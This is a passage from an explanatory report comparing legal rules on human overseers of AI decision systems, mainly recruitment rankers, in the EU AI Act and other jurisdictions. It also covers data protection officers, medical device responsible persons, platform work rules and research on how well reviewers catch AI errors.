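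The requirement depends almost entirely on what counts as "suitable". An agency could conclude that a benefits system needs one reviewer for every 50 cases a day, or for every 5,000, and the memorandum gives an outsider little basis for challenging the second figure. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system in writing. The UK draft at least makes clear that a check is needed for each person affected.

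Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. A department completes a questionnaire about its system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels applies. At Levels I and II, where the effects are minor or fairly easy to reverse, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Training requirements also rise with the level. Level II requires documentation on how the system works, Level III requires completed courses, and Level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have taken them.

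This is sensible because it lets a department concentrate its reviewers on decisions that might seriously harm someone. However, it relies on an accurate impact level, and the department itself answers the questionnaire that determines that level. The rule for the higher levels is also mainly about who decides, so it doesn't by itself prevent a reviewer from approving the system's output without examining it.

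### South Korea: a duty on businesses that offer AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The Act counts hiring and loan screening among high-impact uses. A business that offers high-impact AI, or a product or service that uses it, must have people manage and supervise the system. It must also have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users.

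The Act says much less about the supervisor than Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act does, and it has no equivalent list of personal qualities. The government's 2025 draft of the implementing decree instead had the business publish the supervisor's name and contact details. This makes it harder to pretend that somebody is in charge when nobody is, but it doesn't give the supervisor any time or power. A named employee could receive complaints about decisions they had no means of changing.

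It is also unclear who the duty covers. It applies to businesses that develop AI or provide AI-based products and services, while those that only receive such a product count as users. An employer that buys a ranker to fill its own vacancies looks more like a user. The recruitment firm is more likely to be covered, because it sells its clients a service that depends on the ranker.

### How the six sets of rules compare

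| Rules | Who the human is | What they must know | What they may change | Time, numbers or workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A trained person with authority over the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The decision, before it takes effect | No ceiling, but a check for each person unless the safeguards apply |
| California | A reviewer within the business's process | How to interpret and use the output | The decision | No ceiling |
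| Colorado | An individual whom the deployer designates | Intended use, limitations, kinds of input and main factors | The decision, on request after an adverse outcome | No ceiling; review only if commercially reasonable |
| US federal agencies | The system's operators, and others whom the agency chooses | How to interpret the output, act on it and manage risks | Whatever the agency considers suitable | No ceiling |
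| Canadian federal departments | The official who decides at Levels III and IV | How the system works, with more training at higher levels | The final decision at Levels III and IV | No ceiling |
| South Korea | The people who manage and supervise the system | Not specified in the Act | Not specified in the Act | No ceiling |

The most widely shared expectation, found in all the rules except South Korea's, is that the reviewer understands the system or its output. The UK, California and Colorado also require the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, and Canada achieves much the same by making the official the decision-maker in serious cases. An overseer who met the four conditions in Article 26(2) would probably be an acceptable reviewer in any of these places.

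They differ much more on which cases the person has to review. At the London office, every applicant needs a check unless the firm applies the safeguards, while in Colorado only people who ask after a rejection can get one. This affects the overseers' workload far more than the wording on competence does. With the figures used above, each overseer would have 300 cases a day if every London applicant needed a check, and about eight in Colorado.

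None of the six sets a ceiling on caseload, with good reason, since a limit that suits parole decisions would not suit parking permits. But a regulator could set limits for particular uses, and UK law already provides a way to do it. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. Regulations could provide, for example, that a recruiter who rejects more than 100 applicants a day is not meaningfully involved in those rejections. They could also provide that a brief look at each case counts as meaningful involvement.

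## How does the overseer compare with a data protection officer and a medical device responsible person?

EU lawmakers had two older roles to draw on when they required deployers to assign overseers. The GDPR requires many organisations to designate a data protection officer (DPO), who advises on data protection and monitors compliance. EU law also requires medical device manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC), or responsible person. The law protects people in both roles from their employers, but Article 26(2) of the AI Act gives overseers no such protection. Experience with the older roles helps show how much difference it would make.

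### The data protection officer

Article 37 of the GDPR requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), except for courts acting in their judicial capacity. An organisation must also appoint one if its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions. Member states can extend the duty, as Germany did in 2018 for companies with at least ten people regularly working on automated processing of personal data.

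The recruitment firm would be wise to designate a DPO. Ranking 1,200 applicants a day is large-scale processing, although the firm could argue that ranking someone once isn't "regular and systematic monitoring". It may also appoint one voluntarily.

A DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but needs no particular degree or number of years in the field. The DPO can be an employee or work under a service contract, and several organisations can share one. Under Article 39, the DPO informs and advises the organisation, monitors its compliance, advises on data protection impact assessments when asked, and acts as the contact point for the authority. These tasks don't include deciding what the organisation does. If the firm wants to keep rejected applicants' CVs for five years, its DPO can advise against it, but the directors can go ahead anyway.

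The DPO can only advise, so the guarantees in Article 38 of the GDPR are important. The organisation must involve the DPO in all data protection issues in good time and provide the necessary resources. It may not tell the DPO how to perform the tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interests.

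The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained the limits of the protection from dismissal in a German case, *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz had made its head of legal affairs its DPO in February 2018, then gave her notice that July because it planned to outsource both her legal work and data protection. German law allowed the company to dismiss a DPO only for just cause, even if the reason had nothing to do with data protection, and the lower German courts found that the reorganisation did not count as just cause.

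The CJEU held that EU law permits such a rule. The GDPR protects a DPO only against decisions that relate to the DPO's tasks, so it might not have saved her job on its own. Member states can go further, provided an employer can still remove a DPO who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or doesn't do the job properly.

This limit makes the employer's motive important, and motives are hard to prove. A dismissed DPO in Brussels claimed three months' salary for the dismissal of a protected worker and another 17 weeks' salary for manifestly unreasonable dismissal. His employer replied that he had professional shortcomings unrelated to his work as DPO, according to Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO*. Even if a DPO wins such a case, a few months' salary may not deter a large employer.

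The CJEU considered conflicts of interest in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). An employee chaired the works council, which represents staff, and was also DPO for several companies in the group. The companies removed him as DPO in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, and X-FAB argued that the two posts were incompatible.

The CJEU found that a DPO may hold another role, but not one with duties that could impair the DPO's work. In particular, a DPO cannot determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the DPO has to review those independently. National courts must decide case by case whether a conflict exists, taking into account how the organisation works. The CJEU added that national rules against dismissing DPOs must not protect one who can no longer act independently because of a conflict.

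### How well the guarantees work

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities examined how organisations treat their data protection officers (DPOs). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities work together, published the results in its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024). The authorities received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and the rest from DPOs.

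Resources were a problem mainly in the public sector. Where authorities surveyed only private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 66% where authorities surveyed only public bodies. DPOs in the public sector were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget. In the median country, 45.8% of DPOs worked full time in the role.

The results on independence were mixed. Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. The GDPR forbids instructing DPOs on how to carry out their tasks, but in the median country 13.8% of respondents reported that their DPO received such instructions, and in eight countries more than 20% did. DPOs most often reported to top management only once or twice a year. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said their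 organisation didn't expect the DPO to report to top management at all.

Many DPOs also had duties that could conflict with their role. In the median country, about a third of respondents said the DPO drafted or carried out data protection impact assessments, although the DPO is supposed to advise on these and evaluate the result. And 17% said the DPO took part in decisions about processing personal data.

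The true picture is probably worse. Organisations had an incentive to present themselves well because their answers could lead to an investigation, as the consultant Phil Lee pointed out in IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* and the EDPB also acknowledges. On average, 61% of organisations said they followed the DPO's opinions "very well", while only 47% of DPOs agreed. Different authorities questioned the two groups, so national differences may explain part of the gap.

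These figures are discouraging for overseers. The duty to give a DPO the "resources necessary" for the job is worded much like the duty to give an overseer "the necessary support", and DPOs also have a ban on instructions and a direct line to the directors. Even so, a third of respondents in public-sector surveys don't consider their DPO's resources sufficient, so the firm's four overseers are unlikely to get enough time through the duty of support unless an inspector asks about it. The survey does suggest that open retaliation is rarer than neglect, although DPOs who expect retaliation may avoid giving unwelcome advice.

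### The responsible person for medical devices

The responsible person works for the manufacturer. Article 15 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a company that makes a device such as a smart insulin pump to have at least one person with expertise in medical device regulation. The main guide to the role is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), which isn't binding. The group is made up of representatives of the member states.

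Article 15 is much more specific about qualifications than the GDPR or the AI Act. A responsible person needs a degree or equivalent qualification in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant scientific discipline, plus a year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. Someone without the degree can qualify with four years of such experience. Manufacturers of custom-made devices can use someone with two years' experience in a relevant field of manufacturing.

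The Medical Device Coordination Group expects this experience to be substantive and recent. Filing documents or shadowing a colleague doesn't count. The manufacturer should keep CVs, certificates and proof of experience, which an authority may ask to see at an inspection.

The responsible person must ensure that:

- the manufacturer properly checks that devices conform to the rules before it releases them
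- the technical documentation and the EU declaration of conformity exist and stay up to date
- the manufacturer monitors its devices after sale
- it reports serious incidents and safety measures to the authorities
- it issues the required statement for devices used in certain clinical studies

The responsible person doesn't have to do all this work alone, and the manufacturer remains responsible for showing that its devices comply. The Medical Device Coordination Group suggests that the responsible person audit or sample the documents and assess their content, not just confirm that they exist. The firm's overseers need to do something similar with CVs, but one set of technical documents can cover 50,000 identical insulin pumps, while each of the day's 1,200 applicants has a different CV.

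A manufacturer with fewer than 50 staff, and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, can use an outside responsible person, who must be "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The group thinks the contract should ensure that this person can react in time, though they don't necessarily have to be available around the clock. Larger manufacturers must employ their responsible person.

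Article 15 also provides that the responsible person "shall suffer no disadvantage" within the organisation for properly fulfilling their duties, whether or not they are an employee. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives dismissal and penalties as examples of disadvantage. But Article 15 does not forbid the manufacturer from giving the responsible person instructions.

The manufacturer must register the responsible person's name and contact details in Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, and update them within a week of any change. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its authorised representative in the EU needs a responsible person too. The two must be different people, even if both companies belong to one group, because the second is meant to add another level of scrutiny.

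### The Commission's plan to loosen the role

The EU may soon relax these requirements. On 16 December 2025, the Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*. It would remove the detailed qualification requirements for the responsible person, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*. Small companies with an outside responsible person would no longer need to have that person permanently and continuously available, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission's proposal to amend the MDR*.

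The proposal isn't law yet. In June 2026 the member states were still examining it and had no common position, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The European Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote in December. The Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final text, so the existing qualifications still apply.

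The same proposal could affect overseers in hospitals, because it would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. MedTech Europe, an industry association, had wanted a separate approach for its sector in the AI amendments adopted this summer. It didn't get one, and said it would press its case in the revision of the device rules (*MedTech Monthly May 2026*, 2026). The Council of the European Union reports that several member states support the Commission's plan.

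If lawmakers treat medical devices as they treated machinery, Article 26(2) could stop requiring hospitals to assign overseers to a diagnostic tool, unless the device rules create a similar duty. The tool's manufacturer would still need a responsible person, but that person works for the manufacturer and wouldn't be there when the tool missed a patient's tumour.

### How the three roles differ

| | Data protection officer | Responsible person | Overseer |
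|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | A relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | The necessary competence and training, with no fixed minimum |
| Independence | No instructions on DPO tasks, no conflicting duties, direct reports to top management | No ban on instructions | No ban on instructions or conflicting duties |
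| Protection | No dismissal or penalty for performing DPO tasks | No disadvantage for properly fulfilling the duties | None in Article 26 |
| Named to an authority | Yes, the organisation sends the DPO's contact details to the data protection authority | Yes, in Eudamed | No |
| Object of the work | The organisation's compliance with data protection law | The manufacturer's compliance with device law | The AI system's operation and outputs, often case by case |
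| Power | To advise and monitor | To ensure that the manufacturer meets the listed duties | To override an output or stop the system |
| Side of the market | Any organisation that handles personal data and meets the conditions | The manufacturer | The deployer, which uses the system |

Of the three roles, the overseer has the most direct power over what happens to an applicant but the weakest legal position. There is a reasonable case for giving overseers less protection. DPOs have to tell their employers when they are breaking the law, which most employers dislike, whereas a firm that wants good shortlists should welcome an overseer's corrections to a machine. There are also many more overseers. A bank might have one DPO and 300 people overseeing its credit scores, and special protection for all 300 would make a large part of its workforce harder to dismiss.

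The case is weaker when a correction costs the employer money. If an overseer holds back a shortlist because the ranker has misread every Greek CV, the client has to wait and the firm may lose the contract. The Polish advisers were also only correcting a machine, and their managers still discouraged overrides. Overseers may have some protection under other laws, including special rules for certain people who check automated decisions, but they can't rely on Article 26 for it.

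The lack of a register of names is easier to defend. An authority needs to know whom to call about a manufacturer's defective pumps or an organisation's use of data. It has little use for a list of the people who took turns overseeing a ranking system, as long as the firm keeps its own rota. For workers without protection, the main effect of registration would be a greater risk of blame.

### Should the DPO be the overseer?

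The recruitment firm might be tempted to make its DPO the overseer because she already has some independence, the authority knows how to reach her, and she can take a problem to the directors. She also knows Article 22 of the GDPR and understands why a rejection needs a real human decision.

The test in X-FAB makes this risky. A DPO who moves the forklift driver from 900th place to 50th probably isn't determining the methods of processing, because she is applying criteria that someone else set. But if she decides how much a two-year career break should count for every vacancy, or replaces the ranking with another way of sorting applicants, she comes much closer to determining them. The firm could protect her independence as DPO by reserving such decisions for management, but then she might lack the authority that Article 26(2) requires of an overseer.

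She would also have to check her own work. As DPO, she monitors the firm's compliance with Article 22, which includes checking whether its overseers review applications properly or just click through them. The EDPB criticises arrangements in which external DPOs monitor their own activities. The CJEU requires a case-by-case assessment, so standing in for a sick overseer one afternoon might be acceptable, but a permanent assignment would be hard to defend.

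The DPO's protection might not cover her work as an overseer either. Under the reasoning in Leistritz, the GDPR protects her against penalties for performing her DPO tasks. If the firm penalised her for missing a target for processed applications because she kept stopping to correct ranks, it could say the penalty was for slow recruitment work. The firm could add oversight to her DPO tasks, because Article 39 sets only a minimum list. But the ban on instructions would then presumably apply to her oversight too, and the firm might not be allowed to tell her when to set aside a ranking. That would be hard to reconcile with its duty under the AI Act to make sure people use the system as the provider instructs.

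Even without these legal problems, she would not have the time. Spending one minute on each of the 1,200 daily applications would take 20 hours. If she had four hours a day for oversight and spent ten minutes on each application, she could read 24, or 2% of the total. Her knowledge of data protection law also wouldn't help her judge whether an applicant would be a good forklift driver.

A DPO can do more good by checking the overseers. Article 39 already requires her to monitor how responsibilities are assigned and how staff who process personal data are trained. She could read 30 of the overseers' decisions each month, ask why nobody had opened an application ranked below 500th, and tell the directors if the reason was a lack of time. Because she has access to the directors, she could also raise problems that the overseers might not dare to raise themselves.

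Such checks help only where data protection law applies. An AI safety component that monitors gas concentrations may use no personal data, and the DPO would then have neither the task nor the expertise to check how people oversee it. In 2024, the EDPB recommended that the authorities expand their DPO guidelines to reflect the new roles DPOs are taking on under EU digital laws. Clear advice on whether a DPO may oversee a high-risk AI system would be a useful addition.

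### Would a protected AI officer work better?

Lawmakers could instead create a separate AI officer who, like the DPO, would need expert knowledge, take no instructions, be protected from dismissal and report directly to top management. The officer would monitor how the organisation oversees all its high-risk systems, including those that use no personal data, and would not have to do the DPO's tasks as well. At the recruitment firm, the officer could check that the four overseers had proper training and that the firm acted when they reported a fault.

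This would help most where overseers know that something is wrong but their managers don't want to hear it. In the Robodebt scheme, a protected officer could have objected to the volume targets with less fear of losing their job. But management had set those targets, so reporting to it might have achieved little. An AI officer would therefore also need the right to contact the market surveillance authority, much as the DPO is the contact point for the data protection authority.

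The four overseers would still have no protection of their own, because the rule against dismissing the officer wouldn't cover recruiters. Lawmakers could fix this more cheaply by adding a sentence to Article 26, modelled on the MDR, that overseers must suffer no disadvantage for properly fulfilling their duties. The word "properly" would matter, because a firm must be able to remove an overseer who uses overrides to favour younger applicants. Overseers also need to know the firm's criteria, and new ones need someone to tell them when they have misunderstood a score, so a complete ban on instructions would go too far. Forbidding managers to discourage justified overrides would make more sense.

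Such a rule would be difficult to apply when employers set productivity targets. Few managers would write that they had dismissed an overseer for correcting the ranker, and they would more likely write that she had processed 180 applications a day while her colleagues processed 300. An employer could get around the protection with an ordinary target unless it also covered the time a proper check takes. Job security also would not reduce the number of applications each overseer has to handle.

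Fixed qualifications would be a poor addition because unsuitable people could meet them. The recruiter who misread the scores would easily satisfy a requirement of four years in recruitment, and the data scientist who couldn't assess a CV would have a degree. A minimum of experience makes more sense for the AI officer, who would deal with procedures more than individual cases, but the Commission is trying to remove such a requirement for the responsible person. Lawmakers who have just softened the AI literacy duty would also resist a proposal for a new compulsory officer.

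Small deployers could share an outside officer, as they can share a DPO. But several authorities told the EDPB that external DPOs may take on too many clients to give each enough time. The GDPR doesn't limit the number of clients, so the EDPB advises organisations to check how many an external DPO has. If lawmakers allowed AI officers to work on the same terms, they would do well to limit how many clients each officer could take on.

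## Which laws require enough overseers and protect them at work?

EU law already protects one group of overseers in a way that Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing platforms. These companies use software to assign jobs, set pay and block accounts. Article 10 requires them to have enough people to oversee that software, and those people must be protected from punishment for doing so.

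The recruitment firm is probably not a platform in this sense, because it finds applicants for clients and doesn't organise the work those applicants then do. If it launched an app that offered forklift drivers single warehouse shifts and blocked those who cancelled too often, it would probably become a platform, and the app's overseers would have rights that the ranker's four overseers don't have.

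### Enough people, and no punishment for overriding

Article 10(2) of the directive requires "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight and for evaluating how individual decisions affect workers. As in the AI Act, overseers need competence, training and authority, and the directive adds that these must extend to overriding automated decisions. Overseers must also be protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions.

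The directive doesn't specify how many overseers are needed, but under Article 10 an inspector could object that there are too few, however capable they are. Under the AI Act, an inspector who thinks four people are too few for 1,200 applications a day has to argue that they lack the "necessary support".

The directive's provisions on labour inspectors suggest a way to decide how many overseers are sufficient. A recital refers to the International Labour Organization's Labour Inspection Convention of 1947, which lists factors for setting the number of inspectors, including the number of workplaces and workers and the complexity of the rules. A list for overseers could start with the number of decisions a day, the time a proper check takes and the system's error rate, which can also be used to calculate staffing. Article 28 of the directive lets member states adopt more specific rules on oversight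 by law or collective agreement, so a union might be able to negotiate a maximum caseload.

The protection from punishment is about as broad as a DPO's, and motives are just as hard to prove. If couriers or drivers can show facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the directive requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. But that rule covers only people who perform platform work, and an overseer in the platform's office usually doesn't. Unless national law goes further, an overseer who loses her job after reversing 50 suspensions has to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence.

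Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. These representatives can be useful allies for overseers, because drivers have a strong interest in having enough people to correct the software.

### A person must decide to block an account

Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. A recital defines restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account. The firm's app could therefore flag a driver who has cancelled three shifts, but it couldn't lock him out by itself, even for a day. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

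Some evidence suggests that automated suspensions are often wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. The figures are self-reported, and a hurried human might have made the same mistakes. But if a later review can clear a worker, a review before the suspension could sometimes have prevented the loss of income.

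The directive doesn't define how much a person has to do for a decision to count as theirs. The Amsterdam judgment against Uber suggests that a signature at the end of an automated process won't be enough. Regulators can act against automated dismissals without the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

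Workers can ask the platform to review a decision, and it must reply in writing within two weeks, even if the number of requests doubles. This deadline may do more to ensure adequate staffing than the requirement for "sufficient" staff, because a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a staff shortage. The platform could still meet the deadline with hasty replies, although the directive requires them to be precise and substantiated.

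### Only four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put parts of the directive into effect.

Lithuania only just met the deadline. Its parliament adopted the changes to the Labour Code on 1 December, by 93 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. A parliamentary press release, ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, says platforms will have to ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions. The changes apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

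Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) reports that Italy's decree has been in force since 2 December. A July draft required platforms to assign staff to supervise automated decisions. It also made a suspension or dismissal void if no human had decided it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro*. Voiding the decision helps the driver more than a fine would, because it restores the driver's account, while a fine goes to the state. It also gives the platform a reason to value its overseers, since it can't validly suspend or dismiss a driver without a human decision.

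The Estonian law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest those decisions, according to the business newspaper Деловые ведомости (*Работа через приложения по-новому*, 2026). Slovakia's law sets stricter conditions for platforms and gives more protection to the people who work through them (Teraz.sk, *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia*, 2026).

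Progress elsewhere is uneven. Finland consulted on a draft in July and August, although the working group that prepared it was not unanimous (Valtioneuvosto, *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle*, 2026). *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (Kowalik, 2026) reports that a Polish draft appeared only after months of waiting. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli listed Germany among eight countries that had published no draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had urged the government to present one before the deadline.

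The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. If a delivery platform in Berlin dismissed an overseer this month for reversing too many suspensions, she couldn't rely directly on Article 10(2). A German court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that might not be enough to protect her.

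### Germany's technical supervisor for driverless vehicles

German law is ahead of the AI Act on a different kind of oversight, the supervision of driverless vehicles. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles to drive without anyone at the wheel in approved areas if they have a technical supervisor. The supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and approve manoeuvres for it. If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the vehicle can propose crossing it, and the supervisor checks the data and decides. The supervisor also assesses the vehicle's warnings about its condition and contacts the passengers if it makes an emergency stop.

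The required qualifications are much more specific than the AI Act's "necessary competence". The implementing regulation, as issued in 2022, requires an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, plus training and a driving licence. The vehicle's keeper must also take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor. This protects the supervisor from having to pay for a mistake, but not from being dismissed for stopping too many vehicles.

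The law sets no fixed maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. Supervisors don't have to watch each vehicle continuously, so one person can look after several. But the keeper must ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks, which limits the number in practice, because a supervisor busy with one blocked vehicle can't help another.

For a sense of scale, the American company Cruise told the broadcaster CNBC in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Those assistants did not have the same legal role, and one company's practice doesn't establish what ratio is safe.

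Copying such a ratio for high-risk AI in general would be a mistake, because one person can supervise many vehicles only if a vehicle usually detects when it needs help. The ranker doesn't detect that it has missed the forklift licence on page two, so it would never alert anyone. An engineering degree wouldn't help the firm's overseers either.

While the vehicle waits, it must be able to put itself into a safe state, normally by stopping somewhere safe with its hazard lights on. This requirement is worth copying. If the ranker had to hold every CV it couldn't read properly until an overseer had looked at it, a shortage of overseers would lead to late shortlists instead of unchecked rejections. Clients would complain, which would give the firm a commercial reason to hire more people. Errors that the ranker doesn't detect would still get through.

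### Public staffing figures under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, lets users complain if a platform such as a social network removes their post or suspends their account. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Small companies are exempt.

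Article 20(6)'s phrase "under the supervision" is weaker than the Platform Work Directive's rule that a human being must take the decision. A social network might argue that its staff can supervise software that drafts and sends most of the replies. If lawmakers extended Article 20(6) to all high-risk systems, it would add little to the AI Act beyond guaranteeing a complaints procedure supervised by qualified people.

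Article 42 would add reporting requirements. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months on the people they assign to content moderation. The reports give the number of moderators for each official EU language and describe their qualifications, language skills, training and support. Article 42 sets no minimum number of moderators, but outsiders can use the reports to compare companies. In November 2023, Reuters reported that X had 2,294 moderators for the EU, while TikTok had 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. These services carry different material and may count staff differently, so the figures don't prove that X had too few moderators, but they give regulators and journalists a reason to ask whether it did.

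If the recruitment firm had to publish similar figures, it would report four overseers for about 300,000 applications a year, assuming 250 working days. Applicants could then calculate that there are 75,000 applications per overseer. The breakdown by language might also show that none of the four reads Greek, which would matter to applicants with CVs in Greek.

Headcounts are easy to inflate, for instance by including managers who open the system once a month. Working hours and the number of cases people examined would be more informative. A threshold like the DSA's would also exclude almost every deployer. But the firm already knows its overseers' hours and case counts, so publishing them would take little effort, and clients could ask for them in a tender without any new law.

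### Do targets punish careful overseers?

In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. As an example of how a high volume of work affects people, McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. It isn't clear that they used AI because of the volume, since people also take shortcuts when they have plenty of time.

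Suppose an overseer at the recruitment firm needs one minute to accept a rank and ten minutes to override one, because to override she has to read the CV, compare it with others and record her reasons. If she accepts all 300 of her applications, she finishes in five hours. If she overrides 20, she needs eight hours without a break. If she overrides 30, she needs nine and a half hours and either works late or misses her target. She is therefore under pressure to accept the ranks, even though nobody at the firm has told her not to override them.

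Even if "other adverse treatment" in the Platform Work Directive covers a lost bonus, an employer could still get around the protection with an ordinary target. It would be better not to count time spent on overrides towards the target. Paying a bonus for each override would create the opposite problem, because overseers would start changing correct ranks.

Employers have good arguments for keeping control of staffing. A firm may receive 2,500 applications on a Monday in January and 500 on a Friday in August, so a fixed ratio would leave it short of overseers in winter and paying for idle ones in summer. A single ratio also would not suit every system.

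The platforms' public arguments for flexibility mostly don't address how many overseers they need. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) reports that, according to Just Eat Takeaway.com, eight in ten of its couriers in the UK and Ireland chose the job mainly because it is flexible. That may be a reason to let couriers choose their hours, but it has no bearing on how many people should check a decision to block them. Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt do not expect serious changes from the Estonian law. They may already have enough overseers, or they may not expect anyone to check how many they have.

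The employers' arguments are strong against a fixed ratio but weak against a duty to have sufficient staff. The firm could meet that duty by hiring temporary recruiters in January, or by holding rejections for a few days until its overseers catch up. It would still be free to organise its resources under Article 26(3) of the AI Act, as long as the result was adequate.

### Plans for workers outside platforms

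Many employers outside platform work also use software to manage people. MindLounge cites an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the four European countries surveyed, an average of 79% of firms used at least one tool to assign, monitor or evaluate work. Many of these tools are ordinary scheduling programs, but nearly two-thirds of the managers who used them had concerns about the effects on workers, including unclear responsibility for decisions.

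In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workers in general, under which people would make decisions such as dismissals. The Commission's page *Future of Work in Europe* states that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight. The Commission consulted employers and unions on a broader Quality Jobs Act, which it planned to propose by the end of 2026. No formal proposal seems to have appeared by early December, and even a quick one would need to pass the Parliament and the Council and, if it were a directive, then be written into national law.

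Until then, an overseer's protection depends on which software she oversees. If the firm launched its shift app in a country that has adopted the directive, an employee who decides whether to block drivers would be legally protected for overriding the app. The AI Act would not protect the same employee for correcting the ranker.

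## How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

Time, authority and protection help an overseer only if she can tell a wrong output from a right one. Two rates, both calculated over the outputs she examines, measure how well she does this. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that she changes.

Suppose one of the recruitment firm's overseers examines 300 ranks, of which 15 are badly wrong:

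| | The rank is wrong (15) | The rank is right (285) |
|---|---|---|
| She changes it | 9 corrected | 12 spoiled |
| She leaves it | 6 missed | 273 rightly left alone |

Her review raises the number of wrong ranks on the list from 15 to 18, even though her detection rate is 60% and her false override rate is only about 4%. Because right ranks outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, she reduces the number of errors only if her detection rate is more than 19 times her false override rate. At a detection rate of 60%, her false override rate would have to be below about 3%.

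Overseers have a harder time improving the list as the ranker gets more accurate. If only three of the 300 ranks were wrong, an overseer who corrected all three but made four others wrong would leave the list worse.

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, though some do more harm than others. Inviting an unsuitable applicant wastes the client's time on an interview, while leaving the forklift driver in 900th place may deprive him of a job. The firm might reasonably accept several mistakes of the first kind to avoid one of the second. An employer or an inspector therefore needs to know which kinds of errors people caught in an experiment, as well as how many.

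### What oversight policies take for granted

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is an early and broad statement of the problem. Green collected 41 documents that call for human oversight of public bodies' algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's output. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the reviewer can override the algorithm, understands it, and considers all the relevant information.

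The policies rarely cited evidence that people can catch an AI system's errors, and Green found that most research suggested they cannot. People were bad at judging how accurate an algorithm's predictions were, so they rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. London police officers believed a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently detained defendants whom a risk-assessment tool had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

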